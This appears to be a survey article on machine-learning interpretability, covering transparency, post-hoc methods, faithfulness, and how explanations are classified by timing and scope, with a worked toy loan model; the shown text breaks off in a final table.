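# Before, during or after prediction: when AI models are interpreted, and why explanations of single predictions dominate practice

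## What does it mean to interpret a model?

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a model works or why it produced a particular output. The field that studies it is also called explainable AI. The *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* dates the field's boom to around 2015, although linear regression, which people can often interpret directly, goes back to the early nineteenth century. Methods differ in their timing (before training, during prediction or afterwards) and in their scope, which ranges from a whole model to a single prediction.

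Researchers have never agreed on a definition of interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained that papers routinely declared their models interpretable without saying what they meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

### From data to model to prediction

Most models in this literature come from supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from past cases with known outcomes. For a lender, these might be old loan applications, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid. The recorded properties of a case, such as income or loan size, are its **features**. The algorithm produces a model, which is a function that turns the features of a new case into an output, called the **prediction**. A separate rule often turns the prediction into a decision, for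 instance by approving every applicant whose score exceeds a threshold.

**Training** is the algorithm's search for a good function. In the usual case the algorithm adjusts numbers inside the model so as to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the predictions fall from the known outcomes. Many of these numbers are **weights**. A linear model has one weight for each feature, and its score is a weighted sum:

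score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x₁ and x₂ are features, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is a constant. If w₁ is 0.5, one more unit of x₁ raises the score by 0.5, whatever the values of the other features. A deep neural network also consists largely of weights, but it has millions or more, and they act through many layers of calculation. A single one of these weights rarely has a meaning that anyone could put into words.

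*The Explanation Game*, by the philosophers David Watson and Luciano Floridi, writes the two steps as two functions. The algorithm maps a dataset to a model, and the model maps features to outcomes. People can ask for an explanation of either step, and the answers can be very different. Lipton recounts a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. An asthmatic patient's score was low in part because asthma lowers the score in this model. That correctly explains the prediction, but it doesn't explain why training produced such a model. Hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died, and the algorithm picked up this real pattern in the data. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care could have withdrawn the treatment that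 created the pattern, and an explanation of the prediction alone would not have revealed why asthma looked protective.

A **black box** is a model whose workings people cannot read. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because the company does not publish it. Disclosure can solve the problem of secrecy, and courts have begun to require some disclosure. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, can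 no longer rely on a general plea of trade secrecy and must explain how it weighs each type of data. Disclosure does not solve the problem of complexity, because a bank could publish every weight of a large neural network and its customers would still not understand how it works.

### Why people want explanations

Comparing a model's predictions with the true outcomes on test data, meaning cases held back from training, measures its accuracy. If accuracy were all that mattered, nobody would need to look inside the model. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretations when this score leaves out something they care about. The explanation that would help depends on what the score misses.

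Debugging is the most familiar reason to interpret a model. Watson and Floridi describe an image classifier for farm animals that labelled every training image correctly but mislabelled all the horses in a later test. Only the horse photographs in the training set carried a small watermark, and the model had learned to recognise the watermark. The test revealed that fault. The *Introduction* to Molnar's book lists worse cases, in which the test images shared the flaw of the training images. For example, a classifier that separated wolves from dogs relied on snow in the background, and this did not lower its test scores. Only an explanation of what the model relied on could reveal such a fault before the model had to classify a wolf on grass.

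People affected by a decision want reasons so that they can contest it. A later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of an applicant refused a loan, who might want to strengthen the next application or show that the refusal rested on a false premise. The law in several places supports them. American lenders that turn down an applicant must send a notice with the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the regulations and their purpose require those reasons to match the actual basis of the model's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *Automated credit assessment*, announced a similar principle, that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The case arose after a mobile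 phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. Lipton had already written that a challenge requires reasons that someone could show to be false and a procedure for changing the decision if they are.

An auditor, such as a regulator checking whether a lender's model discriminates by sex or race, needs to know how the model treats many people, because the reasons for one refusal are not enough to show this. The chapter *Goals of Interpretability* in Molnar's book gives the example of a company that builds machine learning into a medical device and has to convince regulators that the model works as intended.

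Watson and Floridi also argue that explanations can lead to discoveries. If a model predicts the course of a disease better than doctors can, it has presumably picked up something that doctors do not know, and an explanation might turn that into a hypothesis. Their main example is breast cancer research from the early 2000s, which linked mutations in the gene BRCA1 to an especially aggressive form of the disease. That research used clustering and survival analysis, so it is better evidence that patterns in large biological datasets can be informative than that explaining black boxes produces discoveries. *Goals of Interpretability* gives a more direct example, in which scientists trained random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote on a prediction) to predict the yield of almond orchards, then used interpretability methods to extract the effect of fertiliser. The result is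 still a pattern that the model uses, which need not be causal, as the asthma case shows.

### Lipton's division: transparency and post-hoc interpretability

Lipton sorted the many meanings of "interpretable" into two families. **Transparency** is about how the model works. **Post-hoc interpretability** is about what else people can learn from the model, which may be useful even if it doesn't reveal the mechanism.

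Transparency comes at three levels:

- **Simulatability** applies to the entire model: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability** applies to the parts: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the learning algorithm: people understand how training behaves and can prove, for example, that it will arrive at a unique solution.

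A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with a hundred thousand features is algorithmically transparent, since mathematicians understand its training well, but nobody could work through it by hand. Lipton's definitions therefore don't support the nesting in a later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning* describes a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits through at most three successive checks on the brightness of single pixels. Anyone can follow three checks, so the tree is simulatable. It is not decomposable, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself and it is unclear why training selected those pixels.

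The vocabulary has also changed. Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" to describe the path from data to model, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to models whose path from input to output can be examined. Two papers can therefore both call a model algorithmically transparent while referring to different steps.

Lipton's analysis implies that no model is interpretable merely because of its type. He argues that a deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough features, can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network, although people tend to call the first two interpretable and neural networks opaque. Even a readable weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system, presumably because people at high risk are also more likely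 to get vaccinated.

Post-hoc interpretability covers anything that helps people make sense of a model without revealing its internal mechanism. A second model might generate a verbal justification, a program might highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, or a diagnostic system might display the earlier tumours that most resemble the present one. Lipton observes that people are interpretable only in this sense. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can inspect the brain processes that led to it, and the reasons may come from a separate process. Post-hoc methods are attractive in practice because developers can keep their most accurate model and explain it afterwards. Lipton also warns that these explanations can mislead, as when admissions officers attribute their choices to an applicant's "leadership" when the real grounds are racial. A method that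 developers tune until users are satisfied may end up producing explanations of that kind.

Lipton said that the division was useful but not absolute. Some post-hoc techniques are meant to show what particular parameters do, which is a question about transparency.

### Faithfulness

The admissions officers' stories lack **faithfulness**, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but is wrong about the model. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge would be better off knowing that the grounds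 for the prediction were unknown. They also conclude that people's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record and does not use race. Both features correlate with race in American data, so a rule that predicts rearrest for black defendants might reproduce many of the model's outputs. The rule would still be a false account of the model, because changing a defendant's race while keeping age and record the same would not change the model's prediction.

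Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so someone can always find an input where the two diverge. The useful question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because tests can disagree. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. Someone explains the refusal by the bankruptcy alone. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the features in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The model still refuses the applicant because of the bankruptcy, so the explanation passes. Another test, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. The model still refuses the applicant because of the unpaid judgment, so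 the same explanation fails. Shanklin and colleagues show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### A toy loan model

With a real black box, nobody has the true account of the model against which to check an explanation. A model small enough to write on one line avoids that difficulty. The running example is an imaginary lender that looks at two features of each applicant:

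- x₁, the size of the loan relative to the average, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2;
- x₂, employment, which is +1 for a salaried applicant and −1 for a self-employed one.

All values of each feature are equally likely, and the two features are independent, so an applicant's employment gives no hint of how much that person will ask for. There are thus eight kinds of applicant, each with probability 1/8. The model multiplies the two features,

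f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

and the lender approves the loan if the score is positive.

| | x₁ = −2 | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried (x₂ = +1) | −2, refuse | −1, refuse | 1, approve | 2, approve |
| Self-employed (x₂ = −1) | 2, approve | 1, approve | −1, refuse | −2, refuse |

The model is artificial. No algorithm learned it from data, and no sensible bank would turn down salaried applicants for asking for too little. It is useful because its two features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A larger loan raises the score of a salaried applicant and lowers the score of a self-employed one, so no single weight could describe the effect of loan size. For example, a self-employed applicant who asks for a loan of size 2 gets a score of 2 × (−1) = −2, and the lender refuses.

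## Does interpretation happen before training, during prediction or after it?

A lender that wants to explain its refusals can choose a readable type of model before training, build a model that produces explanations along with its predictions, or use a separate method to explain a model it already has.

**Ad-hoc interpretability** comes from choosing, before training, a form of model that people can read. A lender might require a scorecard with five features and whole-number points, so that a loan officer can add up any applicant's score by hand.

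**In-situ interpretability** means that the model produces its explanation as part of making the prediction. For each applicant, a model could first select the two or three features that matter most and then compute the score from those alone, so that the list of selected features is the explanation.

In **post-hoc interpretability**, a separate method explains an existing model or a prediction it has already made. In the toy loan model, a self-employed applicant who asks for a loan of size 2 scores −2. A program without access to the formula can resubmit the application with the employment changed to salaried, receive a score of +2, and report that a salaried applicant would have got the loan.

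Methods that make a model interpretable by restricting its complexity have several names. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025) calls them "ad-hoc", an unusual name for something planned in advance, since the term usually means improvised. Its definition is almost identical to one in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's book, but that chapter uses the word "intrinsic". The corresponding chapter of the current edition, *Methods Overview*, uses "interpretability by design", and many surveys use "ante-hoc".

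With an ad-hoc model, only the choice of a readable form comes before training. People interpret the model afterwards. The Gradient describes Lipton's transparency as a matter of properties that people can know before training begins, but this is true of only some properties. The lender knows in advance that its scorecard will add up points, but not how many points it will subtract for a past bankruptcy. The doctors in the pneumonia case could not have known before training that asthma would lower the predicted risk.

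Many surveys have only two categories and put self-explaining models under "ante-hoc". *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) does this and notes that ante-hoc models are therefore not always simple. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* gives as its example of an ante-hoc technique the concept bottleneck, a network that first predicts concepts with human names and then bases its prediction on them. The survey objects to calling such models inherently interpretable, because designers have to take special steps to make them explain anything. A separate in-situ category addresses that objection by distinguishing a five-line scorecard from a deep network with an explanatory layer.

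### Two clocks

Post hoc is Latin for "after this", and authors differ about what "this" is. Some take it to mean training. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) calls an explanation post-hoc if a method computes it after training ends. A review of medical systems, *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023), and a mathematical treatment, *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023), also put the boundary at the end of training.

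Other authors classify explanations by when they are produced relative to the prediction. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of interpretability for language models, calls a method post-hoc if it produces the explanation after the prediction, and intrinsic if the model generates the explanation during the prediction and relies on it. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* also places post-hoc explanations after the model's decision.

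The difference between "after training" and "after prediction" is easy to overlook, because an explanation that comes after a prediction also comes after training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022) combines the two in one definition. Its intrinsic methods produce the explanation at the same time as the prediction, while its post-hoc methods start after training is over and the decisions have been made. This definition has no clear place for a method that works on a trained model but runs while the model predicts.

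Authors who define the stages relative to training also disagree on how to divide them. In *Machine Learning Interpretability*, Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019) distinguish pre-model, in-model and post-model methods, which apply before, during or after the model is built. Their pre-model methods explore the data without a model, through techniques such as summary statistics, charts and clustering, which sorts similar cases into groups. A short decision tree is an in-model method under this scheme, so it falls under "during". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (2022) instead uses "ante-hoc" for everything before and during training.

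Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use a third reference point, the moment when an organisation puts a model into use. People want explanations before then to reduce the risk of failure, and afterwards to establish who is accountable for a harmful mistake. Madsen and colleagues connect intrinsic methods with the first purpose and post-hoc methods with the second, while noting that the terminology is not standardised. The connection is loose, since a lender, for example, can also run a post-hoc method while testing a trained model, before using it on real applicants.

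### Methods that change category

Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that matter most for a prediction, shows how it can matter when a model is interpreted. It is one of several methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes. In the toy loan model, the gradient of x₁ · x₂ with respect to loan size x₁ is x₂. For a self-employed applicant this is −1, so a slightly larger loan would lower the score. In a neural network, a program calculates the equivalent gradients by working backwards through the layers.

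Swamy, Frej and Käser (2024), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, distinguish intrinsic, in-hoc and post-hoc explainability, and classify Grad-CAM as in-hoc because it interprets gradients while the model is running. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* instead uses gradients as its standard example of a post-hoc method, because they work on a network that was not trained to be explained. Whether methods are classified relative to training or to prediction explains only part of the disagreement. Calderon and Reichart classify them relative to prediction, as Swamy and colleagues do, but still call gradients post-hoc. This is presumably because they also require the model to rely on the explanation, and the loan model can compute a score without its gradient.

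That condition seems the better test of whether an explanation is part of a prediction. Without it, a method could become in-situ just by running fast enough. Swamy and colleagues' in-hoc category appears to depend partly on access, since they say its methods need particular architectures or access to the model's weights. They also propose a network, InterpretCC, that selects a few features for each input and predicts from those alone. It gives its explanation with its prediction, so it is in-situ in the sense used here, but they class it as intrinsic.

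Attention weights are harder to place. Many language models calculate these numbers for every text they process, to set how much each word draws on the others. Madsen and colleagues list attention as intrinsic, while Calderon and Reichart list it as post-hoc. Both labels are defensible, because the model calculates and uses the weights during prediction, but an analyst has to extract and interpret them. Madsen and colleagues report that studies of whether attention explains predictions have reached contradictory conclusions. They repeat Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it.

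Calderon and Reichart also depart from their own definition of timing. They count every explanation in words that a language model gives of its own output as intrinsic, even when the model answers first and explains afterwards, which is post-hoc by their definition. Such explanations share a source with their other intrinsic examples, since the same model produces both the answer and the explanation.

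### Trained together or trained afterwards

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, use "In-Situ" and "Post-Hoc" for two ways of training the same system. The system, called LEX, has a selector, which is a network that chooses features for each case, and a predictor, which predicts the outcome from the chosen features. Plausible values replace the features that the selector leaves out. The system's overall prediction is an average over the possible selections:

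p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over all z

Here x is the case, y is the outcome, and z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the selector keeps. The selector gives p(z | x), the probability of each selection, and the predictor gives p(y | x, z), the probability of the outcome given that selection. With two features there are four possible selections: both, either one alone, or neither.

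In the In-Situ setting, the selector is trained together with the predictor to find the fewest features that predict the true outcomes, whereas in the Post-Hoc setting it is trained to find the fewest features that reproduce the predictions of an existing black box.

The two settings can give different explanations for the same applicant, because the in-situ explanation describes a new model of who repays, while the post-hoc explanation describes the model that made the decision. Suppose that in the lender's records every salaried borrower repaid and no self-employed borrower did. A system trained in-situ on those records would need only one feature, employment. But suppose the lender actually uses the toy model, x₁ · x₂, which refuses a self-employed applicant who asks for a loan of size 2. The lender then trains a selector post-hoc to reproduce the model's decisions. If the selector keeps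 only employment and the system fills in the loan size at random, the model approves half the time. Keeping only loan size leaves the same uncertainty, so the selector has to keep both features.

Senetaire and colleagues distinguish four regimes, and in one of them the answer depends on whether timing is measured against training or prediction. In this regime, a selector learns which features to pass to a classifier that has already been trained and stays fixed. The selector's training target is the true outcomes. Relative to training, this is post-hoc, because the classifier existed first, but Senetaire and colleagues call it In-Situ. They add that the selected features explain the combined system, in which the classifier receives only what the selector passes on, and not how the classifier makes predictions on its own. A lender that still made decisions with the original classifier alone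 could therefore not rely on these features to explain those decisions to applicants.

The table classifies eight methods by when interpretation happens relative to training and relative to prediction. The training entry depends on when someone had to prepare for the explanation, and the prediction entry depends on whether the explanation is part of making the prediction. LIME fits a simple model around one input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features.

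| Method | Relative to training | Relative to the prediction | Do the clocks agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through a short decision tree | Before: someone chose a readable form | During: following the path yields the prediction | **No** |
| Concept bottleneck | During: the network learns the concepts | During: the prediction depends on them | Yes |
| Selector trained together with its predictor | During | During | Yes |
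| Selector added to a finished classifier, with true outcomes as the target | After | During: the classifier sees only the selected features | **No** |
| Attention weights | After: an analyst reads them from a finished network | During: the network uses them | **No** |
| Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM | After | During for Swamy and colleagues, after for Calderon and Reichart | **Disputed** |
| LIME and SHAP | After | After | Yes |
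| Written justification that a finished language model adds to its answer | After | After, although Calderon and Reichart call it intrinsic | Yes |

Most of the ambiguity is in the middle of the table. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed 105 studies. Among those that took a classic approach to explainable AI, the post-hoc methods all used LIME, SHAP or both, and the intrinsic methods were all variants of decision trees. LIME is post-hoc and a short tree is not, however the timing is defined. But when gradients, attention or a model's written reasons are called "post-hoc", the reader has to check what the author meant.

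### A formal definition of timing

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, offer a definition that covers software systems in general. Let t_X be the time of the thing to be explained and t_E the time of the explanation. The explanation is then:

- ante-hoc if t_E < t_X;
- simultaneous if t_E = t_X;
- post-hoc if t_E > t_X.

Leue and colleagues give the example of a smart coffee machine. Bob tries several times to order a coffee and gives up. Later, an app on his phone notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. This explanation is post-hoc because it comes after the failure. It also comes from a different system, which Leue and colleagues treat as a separate matter from timing. They call a system self-explainable if it provides its own explanation, whenever that explanation arrives. A machine that displayed the reason itself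 an hour later would be both self-explainable and post-hoc.

This definition makes the source of the confusion clear because an author has to name the event. If X is a model's training, the result is the training clock, and if X is a prediction, it is the prediction clock. But the definition doesn't settle which event to use, and its "ante-hoc" differs from the usual meaning. For example, the lender could put a calculator on its website that tells people, before they apply, that the model would refuse a self-employed applicant a loan of size 2 but grant it to a salaried one. Most surveys would call this method post-hoc because the calculator queries a finished model, but the explanation is ante-hoc relative to the lender's decision on a real application.

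The definition also fits poorly when an explanation does not concern a single event. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* gives permutation feature importance as its example of a post-hoc method. This method shuffles one feature's values across many cases and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The result describes how much the model relies on that feature in general. It comes after training, but there is no single prediction for it to come before or after. Leue and colleagues allow explanations of a system in general, so they would need a further rule to assign a time to such an explanation.

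### The objection that the line is vague

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that the line between ante-hoc and post-hoc methods is vague. A model is transparent only to some people, usually engineers or experts in the field. When a decision tree is too large even for experts to read, an algorithm can still extract a few short rules from it, or compare two neighbouring leaves (the end points of the tree) to find a small change that would alter the outcome. The tree is ante-hoc, but the explanation people receive comes from processing it afterwards.

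The problem remains if people read the tree themselves, since that is also a step after training and they can get it wrong. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people looked at a picture of a decision tree and had to name its most important feature. They tended to pick the one at the top, which is not necessarily correct. A reliable algorithm might be better at identifying the most important feature.

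Sokol and Vogt also argue that post-hoc explanations need not be less truthful. In the toy loan model, for example, a program can try each loan size in turn for a self-employed applicant and record scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for sizes −2, −1, 1 and 2. This record of how the model responds when one feature of one case varies is called an individual conditional expectation. The program doesn't need access to the formula, and every score it records is correct. The explanation is only partial, because a reader who concluded that larger loans always lower the score would be wrong about salaried applicants.

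In their view, the important distinction is where the information comes from. An explanation is endogenous if a method extracts it directly from a transparent model, using the model's own features. They consider such an explanation truthful even if a separate algorithm retrieves it later. An explanation is exogenous if it rests on a second model built to imitate the first, or on a different representation of the data. The second model may diverge from the original, so its explanations are not guaranteed to be truthful.

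This is a good objection to using the timing terms to rank quality. Rules extracted from a large tree and a simple imitation of a neural network are both post-hoc because they are produced after training, but only the imitation can misstate what the model does. Sokol and Vogt go too far in saying that the literature generally uses "post-hoc" consistently and that the ambiguity lies with "ante-hoc". The conflicting treatment of gradients and attention shows that "post-hoc" is ambiguous too.

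### What the distinction is still good for

Before training, a lender can still choose a scorecard or design a network that selects its features, but an outside auditor, or a court examining a refusal from two years ago, has to take the model as it is. Madsen and colleagues therefore see post-hoc methods as valuable in legal proceedings and in banking, where quality assessment already takes place after the model is built. Both they and *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* point out that post-hoc methods also work on interpretable models, so a lender with a readable scorecard can use them too.

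Timing also affects what a developer can guarantee. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls a method post-hoc if it works on a trained model without changing its training. The paper argues that such methods can succeed in principle, but that nothing in standard practice guarantees it, because training rewarded the model only for predicting well. A developer who changes the training can try to make the prediction depend on the explanation. This argument is compatible with the examples of Sokol and Vogt. A program that queries the loan model reports true scores however the lender trained it, but queries alone can't establish which internal concepts produced a score.

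When an explanation is produced relative to the prediction also matters for a more practical reason, because it may arrive too late to use. Swamy and colleagues reported in 2024 that post-hoc methods often took tens of minutes to compute, too long for a patient or student who needs the explanation alongside the prediction. A loan applicant who receives the reasons by letter can wait that long, but a doctor deciding on treatment at the bedside may not be able to.

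## Can we understand the whole model, a part of it, or only one prediction?

A rejected loan applicant and an auditor checking the lender for discrimination need explanations of different **scope**, meaning how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) defines the two ends of this range. A **local explanation** accounts for one decision, such as why the model classified a particular image as a car, while a **global explanation** accounts for the whole model and its logic.

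### Five levels

*Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an early edition of Molnar's book, divides this range more finely and adds a level for the learning algorithm. The table lists the question at each level and the kind of answer each of three model types allows.

| Level | Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm transparency | How does the algorithm create the model? | It picks the weights with the smallest squared error | It splits the data again and again, one feature at a time | It adjusts millions of weights step by step; researchers only partly understand why this works |
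| Global, holistic | How does the trained model make predictions? | All the weights at once, if there are few | The entire tree, if it is short | Out of reach |
| Global, modular | How do parts of the model influence predictions? | One weight | One split, or the prediction at one leaf | A single weight means little, but a unit may respond to a recognisable pattern |
| Local, one prediction | Why did the model make this decision? | Each weight times the feature's value | The path from the top to a leaf | A heat map of the pixels that mattered |
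| Local, group | Why did the model make these decisions? | Average contributions within the group | The paths that the group's members follow | A rule that holds for similar inputs |

The three upper levels closely match Lipton's algorithmic transparency, simulatability and decomposability. Molnar's book leaves out the learning algorithm, because someone who knows how least squares finds weights still doesn't know which weights it found for a particular lender. Safety guidance in the University of York's *interpretability techniques* includes the learning algorithm among the levels at which a system can be transparent.

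Authors disagree about how demanding the holistic level is. Molnar requires that a person comprehend the whole model at once, and doubts that anyone can do this even for a linear model with five features, because nobody can picture a plane in five-dimensional space. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, are much less strict and count the source code of Linux as interpretable, although it might overwhelm a developer. Lipton's simulatability is a more useful standard than either. A loan officer can't picture a five-feature scorecard geometrically, but can work out any applicant's score and say what would change it. A network with millions of weights fails Lipton's standard too, so Molnar's view that holistic understanding is usually out of reach doesn't depend on his stricter one.

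Molnar observes that people usually try to understand a model by looking at its parts. A person can read a single weight but can't keep hundreds in mind. The toy loan model is an exception. Its formula is easy to grasp as a whole, but its two features interact, so neither makes sense alone.

Molnar argues that a complicated model may behave simply near one input. An apartment's value may not rise in a straight line with its size across the whole market, but for an apartment of 100 square metres, a change of 10 square metres either way may well have a roughly linear effect. A local explanation of one prediction can therefore be more accurate than an equally simple global one.

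### One weight depends on the others

Any weight in a linear model can mislead a reader who takes it alone, as the weight on vaccination can in Lipton's flu example. It describes how the prediction changes when one feature changes and all the others stay the same, which rarely happens in real data.

Molnar's example is a model that predicts the value of a house from its size and number of rooms. The weight on rooms may be negative even if larger homes are worth more, because it measures the effect of an extra room when size stays the same. Suppose the model adds 3,000 euros for each square metre and subtracts 10,000 for each room. Of two homes with 100 square metres, the one with an extra room gets a prediction 10,000 euros lower, which makes sense if buyers prefer large rooms. But a home with an extra room is usually bigger too. If it has 15 more square metres, its prediction is 35,000 euros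 higher (45,000 − 10,000). A model that used only the number of rooms would probably give rooms a positive weight.

Modular understanding can still be valuable. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call a model modular if people can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction-making process independently. Their example is the pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Researchers had fitted it to 14,199 patients with 46 features, in the form of a **generalised additive model** with pairwise interactions:

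g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g is a fixed transformation and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows the contribution of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that shows the joint contribution of two. Few people could hold all of these modules in mind, but the researchers found the asthma effect by inspecting them one by one.

Additive models can be understood at all three levels. One curve is a part of the model, all the curves and heat maps together are the whole model, and the values they give for one patient explain that patient's prediction. The toy loan model is also additive, but it has a single heat map and no curves, so its only part is the whole model.

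### How later schemes use the levels

Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, reduce the levels to two questions. Some post-hoc methods address what the model has learned, as a whole or in parts, and others address why it produced a particular behaviour, for one prediction or a group. Neither question covers the learning algorithm, because post-hoc methods start with a trained model.

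BETA, for example, belongs under what the model has learned. It fits if-then rules to a black box, favouring rules that agree with the black box, overlap little and are few in number. LIME belongs under why the model behaved as it did, because it explains one prediction. Other tools are harder to classify. Mitros and Mac Namee also put LSTMVis, which displays the internal states of a network that processes sequences, under why, although it could equally show what part of the network has learned. Nearly all their examples of what a model has learned describe the whole model, so few of the methods work at the modular level, even though the definition includes it.

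The current edition of Molnar's book no longer organizes methods by the five levels. *Methods Overview* first separates interpretability by design from post-hoc methods. It then divides post-hoc methods into model-specific ones, which use the internals of a particular type of model, and model-agnostic ones, which use only inputs and outputs. It sorts only the model-agnostic methods into local and global.

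The modular level still appears under other names. The chapter groups models that are interpretable by design according to whether people can interpret the entire model, parts of it or only its predictions. A regression with hundreds of features and a very long list of rules both belong to the middle group, since a reader can inspect one coefficient or one rule. Some model-specific methods also study parts, such as by finding the images to which a neuron responds most. Model-agnostic methods have no modular level because they don't use the model's internal parts.

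In the early edition, "global" meant understanding how the model works, but in the current edition, global methods describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. A ranking of features by importance is global in the newer sense, but nobody could use it to work out a prediction.

Global explanations in this weaker sense can be easier to compute than local ones. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) considers explanations made up of a few features whose values largely determine the prediction. Income might be enough to explain one applicant's result but matter little across all applicants if the model depends on interactions between features. According to the paper, under one assumption about the data, a simple step-by-step search comes within a constant factor of the best global explanation, while no comparable guarantee is possible for local explanations.

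### Explanations for groups

A **group explanation** covers a subset of inputs. *Scope of Interpretability* gives two ways to produce one. An analyst can apply a global method to the group as if it were the complete dataset, or explain each prediction separately and then list or combine the results.

The toy loan model shows why groups can be useful. The score is −x₁ for self-employed applicants and x₁ for salaried ones. Each of these two rules is exact for four of the eight kinds of applicant, and together they describe the whole model.

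With a real black box, somebody has to find groups that work this well. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, propose an automatic method:

1. Train one model with all the features, and further models that each leave out one feature.
2. For every case, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. Cluster the cases that have similar patterns of loss, even if their feature values differ.
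4. Assign a new case to the nearest cluster, and use the average importance of each feature there as its explanation.

The result explains one case with a global method that the analyst has applied to a region.

A group can also be everyone who meets a condition. Anchors, a method related to LIME, searches for a rule under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) explains predictions for cases the user has only partly described. In the paper's example, a decision tree predicts that a cup of water is liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the user gives a room temperature of −10 degrees but doesn't specify the heater setting, the tool can report that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. The equivalent for the toy model would be that a self-employed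 applicant gets the loan if x₁ is negative.

Surveys classify explanations of groups of predictions differently, so a reader looking for these methods may have to check several headings. Molnar's early edition puts them under local interpretability, while Murdoch and colleagues put relationships within a subpopulation under dataset-level (global) methods. Zhang and colleagues have a separate "semi-local" category, and *Methods Overview* describes global methods that become "regional" when applied to part of the data.

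### Scope and timing together

Scope and timing are separate properties, so any combination is possible in principle. The grid gives examples of each.

| Scope | Ad-hoc | In-situ | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Short decision tree | **Nearly empty:** Dual-net | Rules extracted from a network; permutation feature importance |
| Part of the model | One weight, split or additive curve | **Nearly empty:** image filter trained to respond to one concept | Pictures of what activates a unit |
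| Group | One leaf of a tree, for everyone who reaches it | **No clear example** | Anchors; regional importance |
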